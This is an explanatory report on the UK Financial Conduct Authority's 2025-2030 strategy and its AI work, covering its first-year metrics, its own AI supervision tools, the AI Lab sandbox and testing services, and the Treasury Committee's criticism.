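# The UK Financial Conduct Authority's Strategy for 2025 to 2030 and Its AI Priorities

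## What the strategy says about AI and how success is measured

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of financial firms in the United Kingdom, including banks, insurers, payment companies and fund managers. It is a public body independent of government, and Parliament sets its role and objectives. Its overall objective is to make sure financial markets function well. Its three operational objectives are to give consumers appropriate protection, enhance the integrity of the financial system and promote effective competition in consumers' interests. It also has a secondary duty to pursue those three, where it can, in a way that advances the country's international competitiveness and growth. In March 2025 the FCA published the strategy that guides its work until 2030, including its work on artificial intelligence.

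Firms pay for all of this through fees, and the government contributes nothing. Firms therefore fund the FCA's own AI tools as well as its oversight of theirs. The FCA needs £788.9 million for 2026/27, and expects to deduct £72.8 million in rebated penalties before it charges firms. In the strategy, the FCA said it regulated the conduct of about 42,000 firms. The FCA's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026) gives a figure of around 35,500.

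A firm needs FCA authorisation to carry on regulated financial business, and the FCA then supervises it. The regulatory perimeter, the legal boundary between activities the FCA regulates and those it does not, is widening to include interest-free "buy now pay later" credit and more cryptoasset business. Inside the perimeter, the Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA had 11 open enforcement cases under the Duty at the end of March 2026, up from one a year earlier. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm's business.

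Agentic AI takes actions towards a goal, such as making a payment, rather than only giving answers. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, wrote in the annual report that most firms had already adopted AI. He expected the next phase, including agentic systems, to change the structure of markets profoundly.

### Four priorities and a different attitude to risk

The FCA's *Strategy 2025 2030* (2025) sets out four priorities. The first is to be a smarter regulator, which the FCA defines as being predictable, purposeful and proportionate, and more efficient through better processes and technology. The second is to support growth through investment, innovation and competitiveness. The third is to help consumers navigate their financial lives. The fourth is to fight financial crime, with a focus on people who use their regulated status as cover. The law firm HSF Kramer, summarising the strategy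 for clients, noted that the FCA believes having fewer priorities would give it more impact.

Rathi argued in his foreword that the four priorities reinforce one another. In his account, a more efficient FCA is better at fighting crime, and less crime builds trust. People who trust financial services take risks that suit them, save more for retirement or invest. Lenders and asset managers turn those savings into loans and equity for entrepreneurs, who grow and create jobs. Each link is plausible, but the FCA does not demonstrate the chain, and the later links depend on much besides regulation.

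The government pressed the FCA to support growth both before and after the strategy was published. On 14 November 2024, four months before publication, the Treasury sent the FCA a remit letter listing the aspects of economic policy that the regulator should have regard to. *Response from the Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), addressed to the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, describes how the FCA supports the Government's "growth mission". In December 2025 the FCA also wrote to the Prime Minister, listing almost 50 pro-growth measures it had delivered. The strategy does not mention the remit letter, so the evidence that the letter influenced it is mostly timing and shared language, and the FCA already had its own statutory duty on growth.

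The growth agenda shows most clearly in what the FCA calls rebalancing risk, the view that regulation should allow informed risk-taking and weigh lost opportunities as well as harm. Ashley Alder, the FCA's chair, complained in the launch statement that attention had too often gone to the risks of acting rather than the opportunities lost by doing nothing. The FCA applies the idea to three kinds of risk.

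Regulatory risk arises from the FCA's own decisions. It has limited resources and must judge, for example, how strict its standards should be for firms that want authorisation. Stricter standards prevent harm but make it harder for new firms to enter the market, which weakens competition and affects the prices people pay and the service they get.

Market and firm risk is inherent in finance, and the FCA aims to curb excessive risk while leaving firms room to try new things. Its example is AI in wholesale markets. Trading systems that react faster to new information could make markets more efficient, but they could also increase volatility and market abuse, such as manipulation or insider trading.

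Consumer risk comes from the choices people make with their money. Cash in an easy-access account feels safe, but its owner may miss out on the higher returns that fixed-term savings or shares could bring. The FCA accepts that a reform may therefore benefit most people while a minority do not get the outcome they hoped for, which regulators do not often put in writing.

The FCA leaves open how large that minority may be and how badly it may fare. In the strategy, it called for an open debate about the different types of risk. A year later it reported that engagement on the risk appetite of the system as a whole "remained limited". Rathi insisted in the same report that rebalancing does not mean weaker standards. But without some agreed limit on tolerable harm, an outsider cannot easily tell a rebalanced decision from a lax one, whether about AI or anything else.

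### Where AI appears in the plans

The strategy mentions AI only four times in 21 pages. AI first appears in a list of challenges and opportunities to 2030, where the FCA says it "could transform financial services", and next in the passage on wholesale markets. In the growth chapter, the FCA says its innovation services have helped over 200 financial firms to test AI and machine learning. The other mention is in a short profile of an employee in Leeds, whose data science colleagues are exploring how generative AI could help FCA staff to process information faster and make better decisions.

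That profile, in the chapter on financial crime, is the only place in the strategy where the FCA links AI by name to its own work. In the smarter-regulator chapter, the FCA refers only to "technology" and digital skills when discussing its own work. The chapter's closing page, on rebalancing risk, has a sentence about AI, but it concerns trading. The chapter also describes a problem that AI might ease, since supervisors have around 100,000 cases a year to assess. The consumer chapter does not mention AI. The FCA has since published the Mills Review, a report on AI in retail finance that followed criticism of regulators by MPs, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026).

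These four passages contain little that anyone could hold the FCA to. After giving the figure of 200 firms, the FCA promises to continue "that partnership", but its example is the tokenisation of asset management, which means issuing fund holdings as digital tokens. It also commits to relying on existing standards where possible and avoiding prescriptive new rules, as its approach to technology in general.

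The FCA makes firmer commitments in its annual work programmes, which list what it will deliver under each priority in a given year. The 2025/26 programme, published in April 2025 within weeks of the strategy, explicitly applies the preference for existing rules to AI (FCA, 2025). The FCA published the 2026/27 programme in March 2026 (FCA, 2026). Each programme has four items that mention AI, but under different priorities.

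| Priority | AI in the 2025/26 programme | AI in the 2026/27 programme |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter regulator | Not named | Investment in the FCA's AI teams; new cohorts for the Supercharged Sandbox; AI in regulatory workflows; generative AI to review firms' documents |
| Supporting growth | Help for firms adopting AI, with testing in the AI Lab; work with the data protection regulator on barriers to AI; the AI Lab as a service for innovative firms; use of existing frameworks for AI | Not named |
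| Helping consumers | Not named | Not named |
| Fighting financial crime | Not named | Not named |

The FCA's AI Lab is a group of services through which firms test and discuss AI with the regulator. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power, data and support for early experiments.

The FCA's focus shifted to some extent from encouraging AI in firms to using it itself. Three of the four items for 2026/27 concern the FCA's own operations, while none of the four for 2025/26 did. The earlier programme had promised automation in case sorting and "network analytics" to find harmful groups of firms, but the FCA did not call either of them AI. By March 2026 it was ready to commit to rolling out generative AI across authorisations and supervision, which is more definite than anything in the strategy.

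AI's disappearance from the growth heading looks largely like a change in how the FCA categorised its work. The Supercharged Sandbox exists to help firms, and a year earlier the FCA had listed the same kind of help under growth. The FCA notes in the 2026/27 programme that much of its work supports more than one theme. The July 2026 annual report lists the sandbox under growth again, alongside AI Live Testing, a service for firms ready to try an AI system in real markets. The table therefore doesn't show that the FCA had lost interest in AI as a source of growth.

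The blank rows for consumers and crime also need to be read with caution. Both programmes include data-led detection of financial crime without mentioning AI, but the FCA's annual report describes a platform that uses machine learning and fixed rules to identify firms with a higher risk of money laundering and other failings. The blanks show that the FCA made no public commitment specifically about AI under either heading in either year. A count of mentions also does not measure spending. Neither programme has a budget line for AI, and the nearest figure in the annual report, over £190 million in 2025/26, covers every data and digital programme and the running of existing services.

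### The measures for 2030 and the first year's results

The FCA stated how it would judge success on each priority. To be a smarter regulator, the FCA would have to meet its service standards, do better on the metrics for its secondary growth duty and earn higher ratings from firms for effectiveness. Success on growth would mean higher financial services exports, better access to capital for businesses, the UK remaining among the top financial and fintech centres, and more firms using the FCA's innovation and authorisation services. For consumers, the measures are the share of people who hold basic products such as savings accounts and insurance, the share of those with at least £10,000 to invest who hold mainstream investments, and satisfaction with providers. On crime, the FCA wants cleaner markets and slower growth in investment fraud and authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a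 criminal tricks someone into sending a payment.

None of these metrics tracks how many firms use AI, what harm it causes or how much it improves the FCA's own work. The FCA had promised to develop new metrics for its efficiency and effectiveness in the first year. According to its *A smarter regulator* page, it has since settled on four outcomes for this priority, the first of which is stronger digital and data capabilities for faster and smarter decisions. But the metrics on the page are the three from the strategy, and none measures those capabilities directly.

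The table gives the first-year results most relevant to the FCA's work on AI. The growth figures come from the FCA's *Supporting growth* page, the consumer figure from *Helping consumers navigate their financial lives* and the crime figures from *Fighting financial crime*.

| Priority | Measure | Baseline | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smarter regulator | Service standards met | No baseline given | 46 of 50 (2025/26) |
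| Smarter regulator | Effectiveness score from "fixed" firms, broadly the largest | 6.8 out of 10 (2025) | 7.0 (2026) |
| Smarter regulator | Effectiveness score from "flexible" firms outside consumer credit | 7.2 out of 10 (2025) | 7.6 (2026) |
| Supporting growth | Applications to innovation services | 176 (2024/25) | 332 (2025/26) |
| Supporting growth | London's rank as a fintech centre | 2nd (2025) | 5th (2026) |
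| Helping consumers | Satisfaction with providers | 8.2 out of 10 (2025) | No result yet |
| Fighting crime | Annual growth in investment fraud losses | 5.1% (2024) | 120.6% (2025) |
| Fighting crime | Annual growth in APP fraud losses | 5% (2024) | 19% (2025) |
| Fighting crime | Takeover announcements that follow an abnormal price rise | 37.8% (2024) | 41.1% (2025) |

The smarter-regulator results are modestly good. The rise among flexible firms is statistically significant, while the score for fixed firms is based on only 45 replies and the FCA treats it as stable. The most striking efficiency figure in the annual report, though not one of the 2030 measures, is the time to process a less complex supervisory case, which fell from up to four hours to an average of six minutes. The FCA credits this to automation, which can include tools other than AI.

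Demand for the FCA's innovation services is the closest indicator of AI activity among firms, but it is a rough one. The FCA counts applications to three services and does not separate out AI projects. It also reported 132 applications to the Supercharged Sandbox in the same year. If the total of 332 includes those, they account for most of the increase of 156, and most of the growth in demand was for help with AI. Either way, the FCA concedes that the numbers are evidence of greater use of its support, but not yet of any clear effect on productivity or innovation.

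The FCA cannot yet report any change in its consumer measures, because it reset the baselines to 2025 values and has no later survey to compare them with.

The crime results are poor. Reported losses to investment fraud rose from £552.6 million in 2024 to £1.2 billion in 2025, and reports rose by 38%. Authorised push payment fraud reached a record 248,070 cases. All three of the FCA's indicators of suspicious trading also rose, though the FCA calls the picture "mixed". It reasonably argues that volatile markets inflate these indicators, and that some price rises before a takeover reflect good guesses by analysts or the press.

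The FCA lists the wider use of AI and cryptoassets among the likely causes of the increase in investment fraud, since both let fraudsters work faster and at greater scale. It also lists market conditions that made some investments look more attractive, and does not estimate how much of the increase is due to AI.

In this first year, the measures of efficiency improved but fraud grew, which does not fit well with the first link in Rathi's chain, from an efficient regulator to less crime. One year is too short to test the idea, however. The FCA describes its outcomes as aspirations that are not entirely in its control, which is a fair point about APP fraud. Figures from the trade body UK Finance, which the FCA cites, show that 66% of cases in 2025 began online and another 17% through telecoms, so most started on services that financial firms do not run.

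## How the FCA uses AI in its own work

The FCA's supervisors face about 100,000 cases a year, and the FCA also decides applications for authorisation. Its staff review forms, business plans and other evidence from each applicant, and how quickly they decide depends partly on what the firms send. In its 2025/26 programme, the FCA expected simpler digital forms to improve applications and data, and so speed up decisions.

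The FCA uses AI partly to do more with the same staff, and its workload will probably grow. The government intends to make it the anti-money-laundering supervisor for about 60,000 legal, accountancy, and trust and company service businesses, far more than the number of firms it regulates now. The handover should begin in autumn 2028 and finish around 2030, according to EconoTimes' *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows* (2026). The FCA plans to use its technology "at scale" to oversee these businesses. They will eventually pay fees towards the cost, but the FCA has kept its budgeted headcount flat for 2026/27.

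### Sorting cases and reading documents

Automated triage is the simplest of the tools. Software helps to sort incoming information about firms by risk, and staff put more effort into the higher-risk cases. The FCA committed to this in 2025/26. Some of it is evidently in use, since the FCA credits automation with its faster handling of simple supervisory cases. The FCA did not say in the programme whether a person looks at every case that the software ranks as low risk. Mistakes there would matter most, because a case wrongly ranked as low risk may never be checked again.

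Network analytics searches records of firms and individuals for connected groups that may be causing harm. For example, a lender with clean accounts looks riskier if its director also ran two firms that collapsed owing customers money. In 2025/26 the FCA planned to give the results to supervision and authorisation staff as background for their own assessments. Much of this analysis can work without machine learning.

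In March 2026 the FCA reported that it had successfully tested generative AI for reading the documents that firms send in, and that it would begin rolling it out across authorisations and supervision in 2026/27. The FCA did not describe what the AI produces, though the likely outputs are a summary and a list of possible concerns.

The FCA announced an AI tool for authorisations at the same time. It said its own staff are developing the tool and will build it into existing systems, with the aim of speeding up applications and identifying key risks earlier. It promised that people would remain "at the heart of decision-making". The tool may be the same software as the document reviewer, since the FCA describes the two in much the same terms.

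To see how the tools could fit together, suppose a company needs authorisation to arrange loans for people buying used cars.

1. The company fills in a digital form and uploads its business plan, financial forecasts and details of its directors.
2. Network analytics compares the directors with the FCA's records and finds that one of them used to run a broker that drew many complaints.
3. Generative AI reads the documents and points out that the company forecasts 5,000 customers in its first year but has only one part-time employee to check its sales calls.
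4. A case officer checks both findings against the original documents and asks the company to explain them.
5. The company shows that the director left the broker before the complaints began, and agrees to hire a full-time compliance manager.
6. The case officer weighs the answers and decides to authorise the company.

Here the AI saves the officer some reading and produces two useful questions. The officer's check is the weak point, because if the AI's summary omits the staffing problem, an officer who relies on it will probably miss the problem, even though a person formally makes the decision.

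### Monitoring wholesale markets

The FCA looks for market abuse in wholesale markets, where banks, funds and trading firms deal with one another, by using the reports that firms file on their trades. Therese Chambers, who jointly leads the FCA's enforcement and market oversight, called these transaction reports "the backbone" of that oversight, according to International Adviser's *FCA reporting overhaul to save financial firms £100m a year*.

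Rathi said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026), a June speech at an event run by the trade body techUK, that the FCA was exploring agentic AI as its "first responder" in these markets. It would draw on data sets totalling a billion rows a day. Rathi did not explain "first responder", but the term suggests an agent that examines a suspicious pattern as soon as it appears, gathers the related trades and passes them to a person. He said the technology would work alongside supervisors' judgement.

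Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave more detail about the plan on 19 October in a speech at Bloomberg's UK Policy Series, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). EconoTimes reported that she described agentic tools and automation for supervising the transaction reports of about 9,000 smaller wholesale firms. One of the tools was a "market first responder agent". Smaller firms are a sensible place to start, since there are too many for staff to watch closely. EconoTimes gave no launch date, so the agent is best regarded as still in development.

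With this much data, even a very accurate agent could overwhelm the people it is supposed to help. If it wrongly flagged one row in a million, a billion rows would produce 1,000 false alerts a day. A stricter threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more real abuse.

From April 2028, the FCA will cut the number of fields in a transaction report from 65 to 52, International Adviser reported, and stop collecting reports on foreign exchange derivatives and on about seven million instruments that trade only on European Union venues. If the reporting it removes is duplicative and low-value, as the FCA says, an AI system should lose little useful information. But firms will have to correct past errors going back only three years instead of five, so more of the older records may stay wrong. This matters for any system that learns from past trading.

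### The Agentic Supervisory Model

All these tools speed up work that the FCA already does. Sheldon Mills, the FCA executive director who led the Mills Review, proposed a larger change in *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026). The sixth of the review's seven recommendations is that the FCA consider building an Agentic Supervisory Model, in which AI tools would watch for risks across firms to support human supervisors.

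Mills's main argument is that supervisors who look at one firm at a time will miss some kinds of harm. For instance, if many firms rely on the same AI model and an update changes how it behaves, each firm may notice only a shift too small to act on. Only someone who can compare results across firms can see the pattern, and by the time anyone does so, many customers may have suffered. If the FCA could watch outcomes in near real time, it might step in earlier.

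The review classifies AI systems by the role that remains for the human. Mills applied the same levels to the FCA's own work.

| Level | The human's role | What AI agents could do in supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and Collaborator | Uses AI as a tool, or plans and acts together with it | Search, summarise, draft and check information |
| Consultant | Decides after AI has compared options and made a recommendation | Monitor risk indicators, link evidence across firms and suggest further enquiries |
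| Approver | Authorises actions that AI has prepared | Prepare information requests, findings and supervisory actions, and alert supervisors to outliers |
| Observer | Monitors AI that acts continuously within agreed limits | Nothing, because Mills advises the FCA to stop at Approver |

Document review and network analytics belong in the first two rows. At the Approver level, an agent could read a firm's submission, check it against the FCA's expectations and draft a request for missing evidence for a supervisor to approve. The firm might use its own agent to respond. The FCA would then need a record of every exchange and ways to establish which agent it is dealing with, what that agent is allowed to do, and when to involve a person.

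For the system-wide tools, Mills suggested software that searches trading data across markets for abuse, and software that pools complaints, prices and Consumer Duty outcomes from many firms. Other tools would look for firms exposed to the same AI models or data providers. All of these tools would depend on firms supplying timely, structured data, and Mills recognised that small firms may need simpler systems and more time. He left open whether all the data must be machine-readable before agents can communicate widely with each other, or whether the FCA should allow this case by case.

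Stopping at Approver is a real limit, but a looser one than it appears. Mills reserved "key decisions" for people and recommended automating routine, lower-risk processes, but did not say how to tell them apart. Approval can also become a formality. A supervisor who receives 200 well-drafted information requests in a day may sign them all with little scrutiny.

Mills also warned that a regulator will find more to object to as it sees more. Unless the FCA also decides which deviations are too small to matter, closer monitoring could discourage the sensible risk-taking that it wants to encourage under the strategy's idea of rebalancing risk.

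### The plan to become an "agentic regulator"

Ashley Alder welcomed the review in July and said its recommendations built on work that included the FCA's own use of AI, according to International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*. In October the FCA said it planned to become an "agentic regulator", using AI to automate more of its supervision, analyse what firms are doing and intervene sooner when it finds possible problems, as Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reported. This plan is close to what Mills had proposed three months earlier.

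In a draft speech for the City Dinner in London on 22 October, Rathi described agents that could review cases, combine firms' returns with other intelligence, and flag gaps or worrying details for staff, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). Human specialists would still make the harder judgements, such as whether AI is manipulating a market or creating a risk to the whole financial system. In Mills's terms, this arrangement is closer to Consultant than to Approver. The draft did not include a timetable.

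The FCA has started to recruit for the work, and Rusu told Bloomberg that hundreds of people applied for two senior AI posts. EconoTimes reported that one post covers research strategy and model governance for agentic AI, while the other involves leading about 70 people who protect the FCA's technology services. The FCA's firmest public commitment is still the one from March, to roll out generative AI that reads documents.

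### What the FCA spends

The FCA's fee requirement rises by £5.4 million, or 0.7%, in 2026/27, which the FCA calls the lowest increase in a decade. Its £754.8 million budget for core operations is 1.0% higher than the year before, which it describes as a cut in real terms.

Capital spending on IT rises faster, from £29.6 million to £35.3 million, or 19%. The FCA attributes the increase to "cyclical end-user computing investments", which usually means replacing laptops and other staff equipment, not investing in AI. In its programme for 2025/26, the FCA had put that year's IT capital budget at £32.1 million, which would make the increase 10%. The lower figure appeared only a year later, with the total capital budget unchanged. The planned £35.3 million is still less than the £38.6 million the FCA budgeted for 2024/25.

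Capital spending is a poor measure of what the FCA spends on AI, because salaries for data scientists and subscriptions to AI models normally count as running costs, which the FCA would pay from its core budget. None of the seven exceptional projects it charges firms for in 2026/27 is an AI project. Because the budget has no line for AI, the firms that pay the fees cannot tell how much the FCA's AI costs them or compare that cost with the staff time it saves.

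### Does AI make the FCA more efficient?

The FCA was already deciding 99% of authorisation applications within the statutory deadlines when it announced the rollout of generative AI, so AI can raise that figure by one percentage point at most. The measure is also crude, because a decision made the day before the deadline counts the same as one made in a week. The FCA has more room to improve by deciding applications further ahead of the deadline, and it has set itself shorter voluntary targets for this. If AI helps, results against those targets should improve.

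The FCA is also introducing simpler digital forms in the same year and for the same purpose, so it will be hard to tell how much AI speeds up decisions. The time saved on simple supervisory cases is also uncertain, because the FCA compares an average of six minutes with an earlier time of "up to" four hours. Comparing an average with a maximum exaggerates the saving. It is probably still large, but its size depends on how long a typical case used to take.

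Efficiency also depends on accuracy. A tool that halves reading time but misses one dishonest applicant in ten could cost consumers far more than it saves the FCA. The FCA gave no error rates in its March announcement or in the programme, and did not explain what counted as a successful test. A convincing evaluation would run the tool on past applications with known outcomes, count the problems it missed and its false alarms, and compare the results with those of case officers working alone.

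Such a test could also check for bias. A tool that learns from past cases may repeat old suspicions about small or unusual firms. Network analytics risks treating people as guilty by association, as with the invented director whose former employer drew many complaints. A firm that fails to get authorisation also needs reasons it can challenge, and these should come from its own documents, not from a score nobody can explain.

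In March the FCA responded to such worries by saying that people remain at the heart of decisions. This makes people responsible, but they can still act on a biased or incomplete summary. Mills asked for more, saying that the FCA's own AI should meet the standards it expects of firms. He also recommended that the FCA update its accountability and governance rules and train its staff in AI. The new post covering model governance is a step in that direction.

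In June Rathi told firms that they must properly map and govern their dependence on AI model providers, and the same test applies to the FCA. Developing the authorisation tool in-house gives the FCA more control over its design, but the tool could still run on a model bought from outside, and the FCA's announcement did not name the model. The choice of model matters more as the FCA moves towards system-wide monitoring. Mills warned that firms' reliance on similar models could create common points of failure, and an FCA agent that ran on one of those models might have the same blind spots as the firms it monitored.

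## How the FCA helps firms adopt AI without new AI rules

The FCA also wants the firms it regulates to use more AI, and expects them to do so under existing rules. In its 2025/26 work programme, it promised to support AI innovation through its "existing regulatory frameworks", and so spare firms the cost of separate AI rules. Rusu told a fintech conference in April 2026 that there would be "no new rules" on AI (*Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*, 2026). The FCA repeated this in a June notice, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FCA Outlines AI Strategy Shaped by Industry Engagement* (2026). The Mills Review did not change this position, since the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime will stay as they are, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

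### The case for relying on existing rules

The FCA argues that AI can support growth, first by raising productivity. For example, an insurer that uses software to read claim forms can settle more claims with the same staff, and competition may push it to pass some of the saving on to customers. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* makes a similar case, placing finance among the industries best able to gain from AI immediately.

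The FCA thinks its rules already cover AI because many of them specify outcomes and leave the method to the firm. If a lender's software steers struggling customers into loans they cannot afford, the lender is as responsible under the Consumer Duty as if its sales staff had done it, and a named executive may have to answer for it. Rusu made this argument in a July speech, *Harnessing AI and technology to deliver the FCA's 2025 strategic priorities* (2025). By September she was more careful, saying in *Regulating for growth* (2025) that the existing frameworks mitigate "many of the risks" of AI.

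She also questioned how the FCA could write rules that kept up with AI, and claimed that avoiding new ones gives the UK a competitive advantage. Her point about keeping up is a good one, because a detailed rule written in 2022 for testing credit-scoring models would probably have been little use for an AI agent that makes payments.

The argument about cost is weaker, because it leaves out what firms spend on working out how general rules apply to a new technology. A cautious firm may decide not to launch a product that uses it. Some firms told the FCA in 2025 that ambiguous governance frameworks could stop them innovating with AI, as Rusu acknowledged in July. Rebalancing risk is meant to take lost opportunities like this into account.

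Data protection law is a separate obstacle to adopting AI, and the FCA cannot waive it. For example, a bank that wants to train a fraud model on ten years of customers' payments has to establish that the law allows this use, because it collected the data to run their accounts. In its 2025/26 programme, the FCA undertook to work with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, to assess whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) creates barriers to AI, but it did not promise to remove them. Consistent answers from the two regulators would still give firms one less reason to hold back.

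### How much AI firms use

The Bank of England and the FCA survey firms' use of AI every two years. They published the fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. The table combines figures from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) and the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

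| Measure | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding firms that use AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from third parties | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| AI systems that firms rate as highly material | No figure given | 16% | 7% |
| Highly material systems from third parties | No figure given | 35% | 53% |
| AI systems used in operations and IT | No figure given | 22% | 31% |

The first row probably overstates adoption across the industry. Only 196 firms responded in 2026, and the regulators cautioned against direct comparisons because the respondents and the survey's scope have changed. A government survey in early 2025 found that just 21% of firms in finance and real estate used AI, according to the UK government's plan. Firm size may explain part of the gap, since large firms across the economy were more than twice as likely as small ones to have adopted AI. Use is also uneven among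 the 2026 respondents. Almost half reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten heaviest users had 43% of the total, Wraight reported.

Firms commonly use AI agents but give them little freedom. Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed agents, and the same share used them to support people's decisions. Agents could carry out actions within fixed rules at 46% of firms, and at 22% they had some autonomy but needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that could start and finish actions with little real-time human involvement. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as making payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers.

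The survey's findings on oversight are more worrying. Nearly all firms (94%) have their own policies, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their AI, and about half reported periodic reviews. While 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI they had built, only 24% did so for third-party AI, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts. This is a particular problem for the FCA's approach because rules about outcomes work only if firms notice bad outcomes. A firm that doesn't monitor a system may learn of a problem only when customers complain.

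### What the AI Lab offers

The FCA gives firms practical help mainly through its AI Lab, which it launched in October 2024. The lab builds on the FCA's experience with its Regulatory Sandbox, which opened in 2016. The FCA accepted 24 of the 69 firms that applied to the sandbox's first round, and 18 of them went on to test a product.

**The Supercharged Sandbox** runs on computing power and AI software from the chip company Nvidia, and has richer data sets and more advanced tools than the older sandbox. Some of the data is synthetic, or computer-generated to resemble real records, so start-ups can experiment without access to anyone's bank account. Applicants for the first round, which began in October 2025, ranged from well-known companies to small fintechs, and their ideas included detecting financial crime, improving financial inclusion and checking digital identities. The FCA opened a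 second round on 5 May 2026 with NayaOne, a technology company that also supports the sandbox, and promised to keep helping firms after they leave.

**AI Live Testing** accepts firms that already have a working prototype. They work with FCA staff and Advai, the FCA's technical partner, to check that the system is safe and used responsibly. MoneyAge's *FCA launches AI testing initiative* reported that many of the first applications were in retail finance, including debt resolution, financial advice and complaints handling.

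The FCA planned two cohorts of roughly five to ten firms each, though it said it might accept more. It received 51 applications for the first, so keeping to that range would have meant rejecting at least four in five. The second cohort, which Rusu announced in April 2026, includes Barclays, UBS, Experian, GoCardless and Lloyds with its Scottish Widows business, as well as the less well-known Palindrome, Aereve and Co-Adjute. Their projects include payments by AI agents and the use of AI in credit scores.

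In a hypothetical example, a company uses the two services together to test an assistant that proposes repayment plans to people who have fallen behind on their credit cards. In the sandbox, it runs the assistant on 50,000 synthetic customers and finds that the plans are too demanding for people with irregular wages, because the software treats a high-earning month as typical. The company fixes the fault and applies separately for Live Testing, where it offers plans to 300 real customers and a debt adviser checks each plan. Before the test, it agrees with the FCA to track how many customers miss a payment in the first three months. The missed payments are concentrated among customers who skipped the assistant's questions about rent, so the company makes those questions compulsory before launching the product more widely.

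Synthetic data could not have revealed the second fault, because simulated customers do not get bored and skip questions. The FCA would also learn which measures show early that a debt tool is harming people. The company would still be responsible for its product after the test, and a good result with 300 customers would not guarantee one with 300,000.

The rest of the lab is for sharing information. AI Spotlight showcases firms' experiments, and the AI Input Zone lets anyone interested tell the FCA about uses, barriers and emerging risks. At an AI Sprint in early 2025, people discussed how the FCA should regulate. On 19 November 2026 the FCA launched an online platform, which it described as a world first, that collects real examples of AI in financial services so that firms can see trends and opportunities (FCA, 2026). The platform should be most useful to small firms, which rarely have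 a team to follow what competitors are doing. But a collection of examples can easily favour successes, and firms could learn at least as much from projects that others abandoned.

Most of the published figures count applications and participants. The main exception is Rusu's statement in April that firms had told the FCA the lab helped cut their development time from a year to three months. She did not say how many firms reported this or how long similar firms took without help. Firms that win a place in a competitive programme may also already be faster than average.

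Live Testing should provide a better test, because the FCA committed to publish an evaluation after about 12 months. The evaluation would be most informative if it covered products that firms changed or dropped as well as those they launched. The Mills Review supported a larger lab, but even a very good lab can work directly with only a small fraction of the firms the FCA regulates, so most firms will still depend on what the FCA publishes.

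### The Treasury Committee's criticism

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the financial regulators, published a report on AI in financial services. The MPs doubted that the financial system was ready for a major AI incident. They accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of waiting to see what happened, and argued that this exposed consumers and the system to serious harm.

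The Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance for firms by the end of 2026, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The guidance was to explain how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do to avoid blame if it causes harm. The MPs also wanted the regulators to run AI-specific stress tests, and the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud providers into the critical third parties regime, which lets regulators oversee suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system.

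Before the report came out, the FCA had defended its approach in oral evidence to the Committee, repeating that it was technology-neutral and focused on outcomes, according to *AI regulation in financial services*, an analysis by another law firm, BCLP. After the report, the FCA promised firms further guidance. In April, Rusu said the FCA would use lessons from the AI Lab to publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year. The FCA therefore accepted that firms needed more help, but it offered examples rather than the comprehensive guidance the MPs had asked for.

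The criticism that the FCA has taken a wait-and-see approach is only partly fair. By January 2026 it had been running the AI Lab for over a year and was already testing products with firms. But this mostly helped the firms that took part, and the others still had little guidance. Firms had asked for more guidance well before the MPs did. Participants in the AI Sprint had identified areas where the FCA could explain how its rules apply to AI, according to Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*.

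The financial industry largely agrees with the FCA that AI does not require new rules, and with the MPs that firms need clearer guidance. TheCityUK, which represents financial and professional services firms, told the Mills Review that its members wanted "targeted clarity" on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime. They were most concerned about complex supply chains and technology providers that the FCA does not regulate. Some members wanted non-binding worked scenarios. Others thought the FCA should clarify its rules only where there was evidence of a clearly defined problem, perhaps because guidance can become a rule in practice.

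The October survey gives the MPs some support on readiness. Respondents considered AI's effect on cyber risk the most serious threat to the whole system, and 57% already rated the risk of criminals exploiting AI-related weaknesses at scale as high or severe. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. The Treasury has since designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, and regulators were due to begin overseeing them on 13 July 2026. This is progress on the Committee's request about suppliers, but the designations do not cover a company that only develops AI models, even if hundreds of firms depend on its model.

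### The good-practice paper of October 2026

The FCA published its examples in *AI in financial services* on 19 October 2026, drawing on its supervision, its contact with industry and the AI Lab. The paper covers three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, which means a firm's ability to keep its services running when something goes wrong. It is meant to help firms apply the existing framework, so it adds no AI rules.

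The FCA found that firms were adopting AI faster than they were learning to govern it. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, listed weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring among the problems. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 companies. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reported that the FCA also saw a risk in relying too heavily on those providers.

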